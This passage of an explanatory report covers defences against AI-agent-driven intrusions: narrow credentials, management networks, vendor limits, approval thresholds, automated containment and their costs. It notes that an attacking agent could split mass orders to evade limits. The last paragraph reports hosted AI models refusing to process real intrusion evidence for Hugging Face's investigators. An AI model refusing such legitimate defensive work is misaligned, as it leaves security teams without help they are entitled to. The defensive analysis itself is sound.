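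Service credentials with narrow permissions limit which systems an intruder can reach from a compromised program, and short-lived credentials limit how long that access lasts. Google found one attacker's dashboard that sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Many would have been useless if they had expired within an hour of the theft. But an agent can do a lot in an hour. At Hugging Face, a single credential gave access to more clusters almost immediately, so narrower permissions would have helped more than a shorter lifetime. Expiry is more useful against attackers who resell credentials or return later.

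A separate management network keeps an intruder on an office laptop from reaching the administration consoles, because they accept connections only from a few administrators' computers. These consoles are attractive targets. National Law Review's *Mandiant M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes ransomware groups that systematically attack backup systems, identity services and the software that manages virtual machines, so that victims can't recover without paying. A management server must still connect to every machine it manages, so an intruder who gains control of the server can send commands to all of them. A cloud console isn't protected by an internal network, so its owner needs equivalent rules about which accounts and devices may sign in.

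Limiting a vendor's access can stop attackers who compromise the vendor from reaching its customers. The ConnectWise intruders could take over whole tenants because some of the company's applications had permission to change administrator roles. The problem extends beyond vendors of administration software. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales assistant connected to its customers' Salesforce systems, and took data from more than 700 organisations, as Kovalsky recounts. Customers can remove integrations they no longer use, restrict the addresses from which a vendor may connect, and set an alert for any change the vendor makes to administrator roles. They often can't choose which permissions a product requests, so the solution depends partly on the vendor.

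As a last barrier against widespread damage, the management system can hold any order to wipe or install software on more than, say, 20 devices until another administrator approves it. In a case like Stryker's, where the intruder reportedly used the company's own console to reset devices, this could have limited the damage to a few machines. The rule is useless if an intruder can use one stolen account to both request and approve an order, or to switch the rule off. An agent could also split a large order into many small ones, so the limit should apply to the total number of devices affected over a period as well as to each order. The NCSC's advice to limit the rate of requests from each account, token and session follows similar reasoning.

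### What the controls cost

All of these measures get in the way of legitimate work. A support technician has to switch accounts, wait for a colleague's approval, and explain to a customer why the usual remote tool won't start. A long restoration may fail if a credential expires partway through. If the delays are bad enough, staff ask for permanent exceptions, which is how the broad allowances that CISA found tend to arise. An organisation needs a quick way to grant an exception with an expiry date and a record of who asked for it.

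Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems would go further and remove much of the software. Roth argues that agents let attackers study each target closely with little effort, so a small organisation can no longer count on being too obscure to interest a skilled attacker. Organisations should therefore have to justify keeping every feature, long-lived credential and vendor connection. Removal is sensible for a forgotten remote tool, but harder for a small company whose outside IT provider needs remote access.

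The same conflict is more urgent in containment. According to Roth in Help Net Security, an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". In *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, a notice that also promotes its defence products, Google argues that people are too slow to defend against autonomous attacks. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats*, Booz Allen recommends that software automatically isolate compromised machines, block malicious traffic and revoke suspicious access, within limits managers have approved in advance.

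In the false-alarm calculation for the invented company, automatic isolation based on one signal would interrupt about 100 legitimate sessions for each attack, while requiring two independent signals would reduce that to about one. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the software shuts down. Ending one session delays a technician by a few minutes, but isolating a management server stops support for everyone, including responders who need the server to clean infected machines. A reasonable policy is to automate actions that staff can easily reverse, such as pausing a job or cancelling a token, and to require stronger evidence or a person's decision for the rest.

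That person has to be available. CISA advises organisations to rehearse their response and designate staff with authority to contain an attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, which drew partly on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, considers slow approval chains one of the hardest gaps to close. Requiring approval for mass actions adds to the delay, because removing a malicious client from 5,000 laptops is itself a mass action. Responders therefore need an emergency route, which intruders will also look for.

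AI can speed up an investigation, but only if the model will process the evidence. Commercial providers' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators. A security team that plans to use a hosted model to sort its alerts should test it beforehand with the commands and encoded files that a real intrusion leaves behind, because the model may process harmless sample alerts but refuse real ones.
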